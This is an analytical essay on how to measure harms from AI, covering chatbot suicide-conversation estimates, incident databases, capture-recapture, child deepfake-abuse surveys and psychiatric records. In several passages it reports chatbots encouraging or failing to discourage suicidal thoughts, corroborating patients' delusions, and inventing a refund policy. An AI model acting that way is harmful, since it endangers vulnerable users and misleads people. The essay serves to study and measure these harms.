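That estimate comes from their main example, conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm. They asked in how many of these a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

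Mengesha and colleagues began with OpenAI's October 2025 figure that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They then estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's worldwide users, the US share of those users (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. Their estimate rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Applying the 0.15% to each week gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

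To estimate how many of these went badly, they used OpenAI's ratings of its own models on difult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI published some of the results only as charts or relative changes, so they had to infer those percentages. They put the share of undesired responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after the release of GPT-5), and 8% from October (after an update).

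| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The harm rate therefore fell to 0.56 of its earlier level. The paper prints the division as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but 3/1.7 is about 1.8. The intended calculation is 1.7/3.

Nearly all of this depends on one company's figures. If the true share were 0.3% rather than 0.15%, the number of relevant conversations and the number of harmful responses would both double in each year, and the harm rate wouldn't change. But OpenAI published only one such figure, near the end of the period, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every month. If people increasingly turned to chatbots for emotional support, exposure grew more than threefold.

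The fall in the harm rate comes entirely from OpenAI's ratings of its own models, and the company has an interest in showing improvement. Its test conversations were deliberately difficult, so 60% probably overstates how often ChatGPT responded badly in ordinary use. That would make the totals too high but might not affect the trend.

Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. If those chatbots had a third of all use in 2025 and didn't improve at all, the harmful share for that year would be 42% instead of 33%, with about 5.1 million harmful responses. The rate would still have fallen to 70% of its earlier level. The trend could be worse among teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases and often use companion apps designed to agree with them.

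The yearly totals show an increase of only two-thirds from 2024 to 2025 and don't show a sharp reversal. The same inputs imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%), roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025, and 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). If the inputs are right, the weekly number grew about fivefold and then fell back to about its original level within a few months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

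### What the 59% means

Mengesha and colleagues gave the label "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. To get these weights, they first judged how wrong the estimates of harm and exposure might be. They chose a factor of two for harm, meaning the true number has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate, and a factor of 1.5 for exposure. They then drew many random values from these ranges and classified each draw.

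With these inputs, about 82% of the draws come out as mitigating and 14% as escalating. The published weight on mitigating is lower, at 59%, because an adjustment moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. If the chosen ranges were right, the probability that the harm rate fell would be considerably higher than 59%.

The ranges are the weak point because the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, even though the harm estimate is exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses. An error in the number of conversations would affect both estimates and cancel out of the rate. Whether the rate fell depends on how well OpenAI's ratings reflect real conversations, and the simulation includes no data on that.

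Incident databases had almost no effect on the result. In the simulation, they can only rule out values of harm below the number already on record. The AIID's minimum for 2025 was 10,014, or 0.25% of the estimated 4 million.

### Harms that nobody can classify yet

The framework works best for driverless cars. Because crash reports per mile fell between 2024 and 2025, "mitigating" got a weight of 91%. Even for these cars, Mengesha and colleagues had to piece together the mileage from an industry association's estimates and Waymo's announced milestones.

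They couldn't classify any of three other harms that they examined in detail:

- Data breaches at large financial firms from AI-enabled attacks. Verizon's yearly reports recorded a fall from 117 breaches at large firms to 50, but a rise from 927 to 1,300 across financial firms of all sizes. Nobody knows how many attacks failed.
- Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, while seven federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 searches over several years. State and local police run most searches, but nobody compiles their numbers.
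- Deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI.

The scam estimate also includes an attempt to correct directly for missed cases. Surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to the authorities or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints body. Dividing by 4.8%, or multiplying by about 20, turns some 62,000 complaints about cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025 into more than 1.2 million victims. This is a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude, but the surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and nobody knows how many of these scams used a deepfake. Using the same multiplier for both years also assumes that victims' willingness to complain did not change.

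Crimes are especially hard to fit into the framework because criminals don't disclose their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could have divided the number of scam victims by the number of Americans online, which is easy to find but barely changes. That rate could rise because scammers sent more messages, even if each message had become less likely to succeed.

### Choosing the denominator

Denominators are also missing for some lawful uses of AI. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That estimate doesn't show how many hiring decisions AI shapes, and employers don't have to disclose that number. Santoro, who advised the project behind the framework, calls missing denominators the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance.

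Hospitals have too many possible denominators. Santoro lists three: every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital records 10 harmful outcomes in a year with 1,000 encounters, 5,000 decisions and 200,000 outputs. The harm rate is 1% per encounter, 0.2% per decision or 0.005% per output. If the hospital then installs software that recalculates every patient's risk score each minute, the number of outputs might rise tenfold. The rate per output would then fall by 90%, though no patient would be safer.

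Dividing harms by the number of users can leave out the victims. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Almendralejo, Spain, where students used a "nudification" app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app. The number of harms per user would help describe how people use the app, but a girl's risk depends on how many people around her have such an app and are willing to use it on her.

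### Incidents up fourfold, usage up nineteenfold

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build a much broader measure, similar to road deaths per mile driven, for the most advanced AI. They built one index of incidents and another of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to about a fifth of the 2023 level (0.196).

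The incident index is the average of four series:

- incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AIID
- OpenAI's published figures on notices from EU users and authorities, content moderation, and reports to the child protection clearing house NCMEC
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports to NCMEC
- lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI, mostly in the United States

The usage index combines ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data models processed, and businesses' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to balance the measures that mostly reflect consumers.

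Trout and colleagues tested the result by removing each series in turn and then every possible pair. Removing a single series gave ratios between 0.11 and 0.31. The ratio fell decisively in 44 of the 45 combinations. The exception was removing both the AIID and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' own figures. The ratio then rose sharply, at least partly because the companies had published little for 2023.

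These tests make it unlikely that one odd series produced the result. But the 45 combinations reuse the same nine series, so they provide much weaker evidence than 45 independent comparisons would. The tests also can't detect an error that most of the incident series share, such as a growing tendency to miss incidents.

Trout and colleagues describe the construct validity of their index as weak because it mixes harms that happened, misuse that companies stopped and allegations in lawsuits. The lawsuits include copyright disputes over training data, and there is no reason for these to increase when people send more messages. Models that reason at length process far more text for each question, so the part of the usage index that measures text processed grows even when people ask no more questions. Trout and colleagues also note that three yearly data points can't establish a statistically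 significant trend.

They argue that counting prevented harms inflates the incident index, so the true improvement must be larger than it looks. This holds only if prevented harms grew faster than the other incidents, because each series is measured against its own starting level and a constant share of prevented harms would cancel out.

Trout and the co-authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and many co-authors work for insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon. Two others work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their report argues that insurers could offer AI coverage worth billions by 2030 if they cooperate, and a falling incident rate supports that argument. Still, an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, and the report warns that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Its examples range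 from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

### How far would reporting have to fall?

Dividing a count by usage leaves h × p, the harm rate multiplied by the reporting propensity. The ratio can therefore fall because AI became safer or because a smaller share of harms was counted. If the harm rate didn't change, the propensity must have fallen by the same factor as the ratio. The table gives that factor for the main index and for three narrower comparisons by Trout and colleagues.

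| Comparison | Period | Ratio at the end (start = 1) | Break-even propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full incident index, full usage index | 2023–2025 | 0.196 | one-fifth of its earlier level |
| AIID incidents, business spending | 2023–2025 | 0.087 | about one-eleventh |
| Lawsuits, business spending | 2023–2025 | 0.121 | about one-eighth |
| OpenAI's moderation figures, ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 0.875 | seven-eighths |

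For the full index, the propensity would have to fall from, say, 10% to 2% in two years, or by more than half each year. A fall that fast would be remarkable for a mandatory crash register, but it is quite possible for an archive run by a small group. If AI harms had grown nineteenfold along with usage, the AIID's contributors would not have submitted nineteen times as many articles, and its editors would not have had time to process them.

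Trout and colleagues also suspect that growing media attention has raised the AIID's count, but that growing under-reporting has lowered it by much more. If so, the AIID's low ratio is poor evidence that AI became safer.

OpenAI's own figures are the most comparable, since both come from the same company. They also show the smallest improvement: moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while messages grew 5.8-fold. The bias may go the other way here, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations. If OpenAI had become 50% better at finding them, the true rate would have fallen to 0.58 of its earlier level instead of 0.875.

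A similar calculation applies to severity, because an invented legal citation and a death count equally in the index. If the average incident in 2025 did five times as much damage as in 2023, damage per unit of usage would have stayed about the same. An insurer setting a premium would care more about damage per unit of usage than about the number of incidents.

### Estimating missed cases from two lists

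Comparing two incomplete lists of cases of the same harm can show roughly how many cases are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), which adapts the method to disease registries, cites studies that used it to estimate missed cases of cancer, tuberculosis and HIV.

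Suppose there are N cases in total. The first list contains n₁ of them, the second contains n₂, and m cases are on both. If being on one list doesn't affect a case's chance of being on the other, the first list should contain the same share of the second list's cases as of all cases:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N

Rearranging gives the estimate:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one list has 200 cases, the other has 150 and 60 are on both, the first list contains 40% of the second list's cases. It should therefore contain about 40% of all cases, so the total is about 200 / 0.4 = 500. Together the lists contain 290 different cases, so about 210 are on neither.

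Researchers have adapted this approach to events that resemble AI incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates how many fatal incidents several overlapping reporting systems missed. It estimates deaths separately, since an incident may involve one death or hundreds. An estimate for AI would also need to separate incidents from victims, because one entry in the AIID can cover one victim or thousands.

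### Why AI databases would give too low an answer

The formula fails if the lists' compilers find cases in the same way. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms and newspapers report 250 of them. Two archives independently pick cases from the newspapers, one taking 100 and the other 75. By chance they will share about 30, so the formula gives 100 × 75 / 30 = 250. That is a good estimate of how many harms reached the news, but it misses the 750 that didn't. Those harms couldn't appear on either list, and adding a third news archive wouldn't help.

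Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and AIM probably draw on largely the same sources, so a two-list estimate from these archives would tend to be too low.

Even when the lists are independent, the estimate can also be far too low if some harms are much easier to find than others. Suppose 100 harms are easy to find and each have a 50% chance of appearing on each list, while 900 are hard to find and each have a 1% chance. Each list will contain about 59 cases, and they will share about 25. The formula then gives about 139 harms instead of 1,000. An analyst could estimate the two kinds separately, as the study of migrant deaths does for different groups of incidents. But each list would contain only about nine of the hard-to-find harms, and usually none would be on both, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

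Matching errors can push the estimate up instead. If an analyst recognises only 45 of the 60 shared cases in the first example, the estimate rises from 500 to 667. This is a risk with AI incidents, since one archive may list a crash on its own while another files it under a wider investigation.

There seems to be no published two-list estimate for AI incidents, although the data to make one exist. Jiao and colleagues pooled 1,331 incidents involving children from AIM, AIAAIC and the AIID, and excluded duplicates, which would be the most useful part of the data for a two-list estimate.

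Allmendinger and colleagues merged the same three databases on a larger scale. They ended up with 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 only from AIM. Treat the AIID and AIAAIC as one list and AIM as the other. The estimated total would then depend heavily on how many of the 2,872 AIM also contained:

| Assumed number on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|
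| 500 | about 38,000 |
| 1,000 | about 20,500 |
| 2,000 | about 11,700 |

These overlaps are invented. The real overlap would be hard to establish because Allmendinger and colleagues set their software to keep records separate when in doubt. That is sensible for a database, since a wrong merger erases an incident, but it makes the overlap too small and the estimated total too large. They also matched records partly by shared news articles, so many of their matches are cases where the databases used the same source.

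Even the largest of these totals is about a hundredth of the 4 million harmful chatbot responses that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025 alone. The two figures count different things, but most of those conversations were private and had no chance of becoming news.

Comparing lists of cases compiled in different ways would give a better estimate. For example, researchers could compare suicides linked to chatbots in news archives with those in coroners' records, or users' complaints with a company's own logs. The second comparison would need companies' cooperation. The founder of the AI Incident Database wrote that efforts to solve the AI safety data problem had probably reached "an impasse". He thinks companies' legal and engineering departments will have to work together more closely to end it.

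### What raw counts are still good for

A minimum count of errors can sometimes disprove a claim without correcting for missed cases. Suppose a vendor claims that its system makes a dangerous error less than once in a million uses. If people have used it at most 10 million times and investigators have confirmed 100 dangerous errors, the true rate is at least ten times the claimed limit. Any missed cases would make the rate higher still. The list of cases can therefore be very incomplete, as long as the cases are real and distinct and the estimate of usage errs on the high side.

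A low minimum count may also be enough to justify action. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented ten wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition by the end of 2024. Police forces could decide from that count to require independent evidence before an arrest, without knowing whether the true number was 20 or 2,000. When Mengesha and colleagues consulted AI risk professionals, they found that even a minimum would help government staff with risk assessments.

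Merging databases raises the minimum count of incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues assembled 9,001 incidents, and their count is more useful than any one archive's total because they screened AIM's reports for actual harm and tried to remove duplicates. Some of the incidents are still only allegations.

The strongest argument for keeping raw counts is that they can draw attention to harms nobody was looking for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists the discovery of new risks among the main uses of incident reports. An analyst can't write a monitoring question about a harm that nobody has described. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't identify new ways AI does harm.

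TIME reported a rise in incident reports in the category that includes "ChatGPT psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop during long conversations with a chatbot.

Reading many incidents together can reveal types of harm that existing categories leave out. Jiao and colleagues found that categories designed for adults didn't fit some cases involving children, so they added types such as sexualisation, compulsive use and over-reliance on a chatbot. Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID's reliance on the media limits what engineers can learn from it, but find it valuable for studying patterns in harms and in how institutions respond to them.

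## Asking a known population about harm

Some harms never reach any list, so comparing lists can't recover them. Researchers can instead draw a random sample from a known population and ask everyone in it whether they have suffered the harm. The sample provides the denominator for calculating a rate, and it is as likely to include someone who never told anybody as someone who called the police.

### Why crime statisticians also ask victims

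A crime appears in police records only if somebody reports it and an officer writes it down, so police figures depend on reporting propensity, just as incident counts do. Many governments therefore also run victim surveys. The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of households which crimes they have suffered and whether they told the police, so it estimates both the amount of crime and the reporting propensity.

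Police records are still better than surveys for some purposes. Murder victims can't answer a questionnaire, and a national sample contains too few victims of a rare crime to reveal much about one town.

Brazil has both recorded case counts and survey figures for the sexual abuse of children. According to ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm in Brazil* (2026), recorded cases involving child sexual abuse material rose from 1,767 in 2020 to 3,158 in 2024. The three organisations also surveyed 1,029 internet users aged 12 to 17, and 3% said that somebody had shared sexual images of them without permission in the past year. *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a later report from UNICEF's research office, UNICEF Innocenti, scales that 3% up to about 466,000 children.

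That is nearly 150 children for every recorded case. One police case can involve many children, but the gap is much too large for this to explain all of it. The gap also makes the rise in recorded cases hard to interpret. If the number of victims had stayed at 466,000, an increase from about four to seven recorded cases per 1,000 victims would produce the whole rise.

Across the 21 countries in the same research project, victims reported fewer than 1% of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and told nobody about 41%. Complaints to platforms seem to be much more common. In Brazil, 38% of the children who had suffered abuse on social media had reported it on the app where it happened. Platforms may therefore have records of far more cases than the police do, though outsiders rarely see them.

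### 1,331 incidents and 1.2 million children

Two totals published in 2026 for AI harm to children differ by a factor of about 900. Jiao and colleagues pooled 1,331 incidents, 1,143 of them from AIM. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimated that at least 1.2 million children in only 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in a single year.

The two totals differ in what they include, and most of the differences should have made the number of incidents larger. Jiao and colleagues included every kind of AI harm to children, from compulsive chatbot use to a school security system that mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Their search was worldwide and covered more than a decade, and they accepted cases where there was only a credible risk of harm. They classified 316 of the incidents as sexualisation.

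One incident can have many victims, as at the Spanish school where students made fake nudes of their classmates. But even if each of the 316 incidents had involved 50 children, the total would be 15,800, or just over 1% of UNICEF's estimate.

Jiao and colleagues write that "prevalence" in their paper means frequency among publicly reported incidents, not among children. They also warn against concluding that sexualisation is a bigger problem than dependence on chatbots just because their collection has more cases of it. The UNICEF survey can't be used to tell which problem is bigger either, because it covered sexual abuse but not dependence.

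AIM lists the survey itself as one incident, in an entry titled *AI-Facilitated Sexual Violence Against Children in Brazil* (OECD, 2026). The entry's summary cites about 3 million Brazilian children, a figure that covers every form of technology-facilitated sexual abuse in the survey. Only about 500,000 of those children reported AI-made images.

Counts of abusive images don't measure the number of victims either. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. One child may appear in hundreds of these, and a fake that stays in a class group chat will probably never reach an analyst.

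### Where the 1.2 million comes from

UNICEF's statement that 1.2 million children had "disclosed" the abuse was based on an estimate. Survey teams questioned about 1,000 children in each country, and roughly 200 children in total said they had experienced it. The teams then multiplied the share who said yes by the number of internet users aged 12 to 17.

Children read a list of experiences and answered how often each had happened to them in the past year. The relevant item was "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". The researchers counted any answer other than "never" as a yes. In Brazil, children typed their answers to sensitive questions into a tablet instead of saying them aloud to an interviewer.

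UNICEF Innocenti later published results for nine of the 11 countries, with a total of 1.1 million. The other two must be among Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia, the only other countries that UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm* lists for this phase of the project. The last column of the table is based on an assumed sample of exactly 1,000 children per country and does not account for the weighting of the sample.

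| Country | Share who said yes | Estimated number of children | Approximate yes answers in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.0% | 502,000 | 30 |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 280,000 | 12 |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 180,000 | 14 |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 96,000 | 22 |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 47,000 | 41 |
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 5,300 | 43 |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 2,300 | 6 |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 1,200 | 6 |
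| Montenegro | 0.4% | 200 | 4 |

Brazil and Pakistan account for 70% of the total. Pakistan's 280,000 is based on about a dozen children who answered yes, each representing about 23,000 others. With so few yes answers, chance alone gives a range of roughly 160,000 to 490,000 for Pakistan, and 0.85 to 1.4 million for the nine countries together. The true ranges are wider because the researchers sampled children in clusters, and children in the same area tend to have similar experiences.

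The survey also left out children who did not live in private households or had not used the internet in the past three months. In Brazil, the teams skipped unsafe or inaccessible areas with about 5% of the population, and the response rate was 53%. If the rate of deepfake abuse among the 47% who did not respond was 1%, the overall Brazilian figure would be 2.1% instead of 3%, and if it was 6%, the figure would be 4.4%.

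A response rate of 53% is not especially low for this kind of work. The rate was 30% for the US crime survey's 2022 supplement on school crime, according to the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs. The office's researchers also tested whether parents could answer for children aged 12 to 17, and got broadly similar estimates, with some variation by type of crime and age. Asking parents would probably work badly for sexual deepfakes, because children in the UNICEF project had told their mothers about only 11% of cases of abuse.

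ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF wrote that the Brazilian survey "does not intend to measure prevalence", yet they scaled its results up to the whole country, and UNICEF called the results "national prevalence estimates" in its statement. They were cautious mainly because children may hide abuse out of shame or fear, which would make the true number higher. The survey is still far better evidence of the level of harm than any count of incidents. It shows that the number of victims is probably closer to a million than to a thousand.

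The survey provides no evidence about the trend, because the researchers have asked the question about AI only once. UNICEF nevertheless said that the new figures confirmed the scale of a "fast-growing threat". A repeat survey of the same size would detect only large changes. A fall in the Brazilian share from 3% to 2%, for example, would mean about 20 yes answers instead of 30, which could easily happen by chance.

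The survey is also weak evidence for ranking countries. The share of children reporting any technology-facilitated sexual abuse ranged from 4% in Armenia to 43% in the Philippines. UNICEF Innocenti warns against comparing countries this way because children in some places may be more willing to disclose abuse or better at recognising it.

### When most of the yes answers are false

In surveys about a rare harm, false reports can matter more than under-reporting, which is the usual worry in surveys of abuse. Suppose 0.5% of people have suffered a harm. In a survey, 90% of them report it, and 1% of everyone else wrongly reports it too. The table shows the results for a sample of 10,000.

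| | Victims | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| People who say yes | 45 | about 100 | about 145 |

In the survey, 1.4% of people say they have suffered the harm. That is almost three times the true share, and more than two-thirds of the yes answers are false. Non-victims outnumber victims 199 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among non-victims produces more yes answers than the victims give. An error rate of 1% is plausible, because some people tap the wrong box, misread the question or count something that happened to a friend, and some teenagers say yes to everything as a joke.

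Let t be the true share of victims and q the share of the sample who say yes. Let s be the share of victims who say yes, and f the share of non-victims who do. Then:

q = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, t = (0.01445 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.005, which recovers the true 0.5%. But the result depends heavily on f. An analyst who assumed f was 0.5% instead of 1% would get a corrected share of 1.1%, more than double the true share, and one who assumed 1.5% would get a negative share.

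Nobody has published s or f for the deepfake question, but the survey's results limit how large f can be. In Armenia, Montenegro and Serbia, only about 0.5% of children said yes, including any who did so wrongly. If non-victims wrongly say yes equally often everywhere, f is unlikely to be much above 0.5%.

The nine countries have about 59 million internet users aged 12 to 17, of whom an estimated 1.9% would say yes. If f, the share of non-victims who say yes, is 0.5% and every victim answers truthfully, the corrected total is about 820,000 children instead of 1.1 million. If only half of victims say yes, it is about 1.65 million. The survey's estimate is therefore reasonably robust to these errors. However, the calculation assumes that f is constant, which could be wrong because children may be quicker to suspect a deepfake in countries where deepfakes are often in the news.

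Researchers can reduce false answers by asking everyone who says yes what happened, when, and how they found out. This takes longer and may distress victims, but a dozen short descriptions would make Pakistan's figure much easier to trust.

### Things people can't know or don't remember correctly

UNICEF Innocenti acknowledges that a child may not know that a fake image of her exists. Even if she sees it, she may not know how it was made. A young woman in Montenegro described a picture of her head on someone else's body, which people could make with ordinary photo software long before generative AI. The survey question therefore measures how many children believe that somebody used AI to make sexual images of them. Whether AI was actually used hardly matters to the child, but it affects estimates of how much harm AI has added.

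Fraud surveys of adults have the same problem. A pensioner knows that her savings are gone, but not whether the caller who sounded like her grandson was using a cloned voice or was a good mimic. Victim surveys can measure fraud itself well, and they are the source of the estimate that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain. To find out how often AI is involved, researchers would do better to ask about details that people can observe, such as whether they recognised the voice, and compare the answers with investigators' findings.

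Asking people directly whether AI has harmed them works worst for hidden decisions. Someone who doesn't know that a biased program rejected their job application will answer no. If 1% of such victims say yes and 1% of everyone else does too, s equals f and the correction requires dividing by zero. The survey then can't be used to estimate how common the harm is, however large the sample.

A broad question also leaves respondents to decide what counts as harm. One person may say yes because an AI search result wasted his afternoon, while another who lost work to an image generator may say no because he blames the economy.

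People asked about the past year often include events that happened somewhat earlier, an error that survey researchers call telescoping. If respondents include everything from the past 15 months and the harm occurs at a steady rate, a survey will count 25% too many events. Interviewers for the US crime survey return to the same addresses every six months, which makes it easier to spot an event that somebody has already reported.

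Publicity can change the answers too. Fieldwork in Brazil ended in March 2025, nine months before Grok began producing undressed images of people on X. A repeat survey in 2026 would probably find more yes answers, partly because more people had made such images and partly because more children knew it was possible. To separate these causes, researchers could also ask about a similar harm that doesn't involve AI, such as the sharing of real intimate photos. If reports of both rose together, a plausible explanation would be that children had become more open about such harms.

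### Following the same people over time

A single survey can't establish whether an experience came before the problems associated with it. ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF found that children in Brazil who had suffered technology-facilitated abuse were about five times as likely as others to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. Abuse may well have caused much of this, but perpetrators also look for children who are already isolated or unhappy. The three organizations note that their data can't separate cause from effect.

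Research on chatbots often has the same difficulty separating cause from effect. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 publications and reports that problematic use, marked by dependency and withdrawal, correlates with symptoms of mental illness. This could be because chatbots make some people worse, or because people who are already unwell turn to chatbots for company.

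A panel survey helps by questioning the same people repeatedly. Suppose researchers measure distress in January, when no panel members use a companion chatbot, and again in July, when a fifth of them do.

| Average distress score | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who started using a chatbot | 11 | 12 | +1 |
| People who didn't | 9 | 9 | 0 |

A survey in July alone would show a gap of three points. The panel shows that two of those points were there before anyone used a chatbot, so chatbots can't have caused them. The remaining point might be an effect of chatbots, or of something else that happened between the surveys, such as a break-up that made people both lonelier and more likely to download the app. A panel rules out fixed differences between people as the cause, but only a randomised trial or a good natural experiment can rule out changes like that.

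Researchers also have to ask often enough to establish the order of events. The clinical article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. In a panel with yearly interviews, someone could start using a chatbot, become ill and recover between interviews. Weekly questions would catch this, but they cost more and tire people out. They may also change behaviour, since people who have to report their chatbot use every week may start to cut down.

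Dropout is usually the larger problem. If 10% of the remaining members leave after each round, only 59% remain after five rounds. This biases the results if people who suffer harm are more likely to leave. Suppose 5% of a panel become seriously unwell, and half of them drop out, compared with 20% of the others. Among those who remain, the share who became unwell is 3.2%, so the panel understates the rate by more than a third. Researchers can partly correct for this using people's answers from earlier rounds, but those answers look the same for someone who was well in March and left because of a crisis in April as for someone who left out of boredom.

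Severe harms are also too rare for most panels to measure. If one person in 1,400 has a chatbot-related crisis, a panel of 2,000 will contain one or two cases. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* calls for long-term studies of whole populations to find out how common such harm is. Those studies would need to be very large or use existing records.

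### Searching health records

Health records, like surveys, cover a defined group of people, but nobody has to agree to an interview. In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched about 10.7 million clinical notes from a large Danish psychiatric service, up to June 2025, for 22 terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 181 notes on 126 patients, read them, and judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot.

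Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the harm was mostly worsened delusions, with some cases of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The researchers identified possible harm in about one in 1,400 of the nearly 54,000 patients in the records.

The rate of harm in the Danish patients' notes is a minimum based on what clinicians wrote down, and the true rate could be much higher. Only 0.2% of the patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot, while *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. The survey respondents were members of the general public in Germany and the UK and chatbot users in the US, and the Danish notes include earlier periods when fewer people used chatbots. Still, if a tenth of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, fewer than one in 40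 of those users would have a note that mentioned it.

It would be just as wrong to divide 38 by 126 and conclude that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them, because a psychiatrist is much more likely to write about a chatbot when a patient believes it is sending him secret messages than when he uses it to plan a holiday.

The number of relevant notes grew over time, but Østergaard told NR Times that part of the increase was probably due to greater awareness among the staff who write them. He also called the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right on both points, so the study can establish a minimum number of cases but not a trend.

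The notes also cannot establish that a chatbot caused anyone's illness. Mania itself can lead a person to spend all night typing to a chatbot. In the case report on substance-induced psychosis, the clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several factors that reinforced each other, not as the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, reports that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it, which may be what a clinician most needs to know.

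AIM has one entry for the Danish study, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). Its summary describes "a study of 54,000 Danish mental health patients". The researchers searched the records of those patients and found evidence of harm in 38, but the summary leaves out the second number, so a reader could easily think there was evidence of harm in all 54,000.

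Clinicians could make these records much more useful by asking every new patient about chatbots. The case report suggests asking which models patients use, what for, how often, and how that use affects their work and relationships. Researchers could then compare users with non-users and check whether symptoms began before or after chatbot use.

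## Natural experiments and trials

Even if a health service asked every patient about chatbots and recorded every crisis among those who used them, it could not tell from its records how many of the crises chatbots had caused. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had 100 million users of average risk, about 9,000 would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect on anyone. Many would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have talked to it about dying. If the chatbot caused 500 additional deaths and prevented 700, a perfect record would contain 8,800 deaths, with nothing to identify the 500 it caused and no trace of the 700 it prevented.

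To estimate what AI caused, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They cannot observe what would have happened, so they use a comparison group of similar people who did not have the AI system. In a randomised trial, they choose this group by lottery. In a natural experiment, the group results from something they did not control, such as a ban or a company's launch schedule.

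### Difference-in-differences

The usual method for natural experiments compares changes, not levels:

Effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

A is the average outcome in the group whose access to AI changed, and B is the average in the comparison group. The numbers 1 and 2 stand for before and after the change. In a hypothetical example, a companion chatbot launches in one province but not in a neighboring one, and researchers track the share of teenagers in serious distress in both.

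| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province with the chatbot | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Neighbouring province | 15% | 19% | +4 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +2 points |

With this method, the estimated effect of the chatbot is a two-point rise in distress. Looking only at the first province would give an estimate of six points, but distress rose by four points even where nobody had the chatbot. The estimate would be seven points if the two provinces were compared only after the launch, because distress was already higher in the first province.

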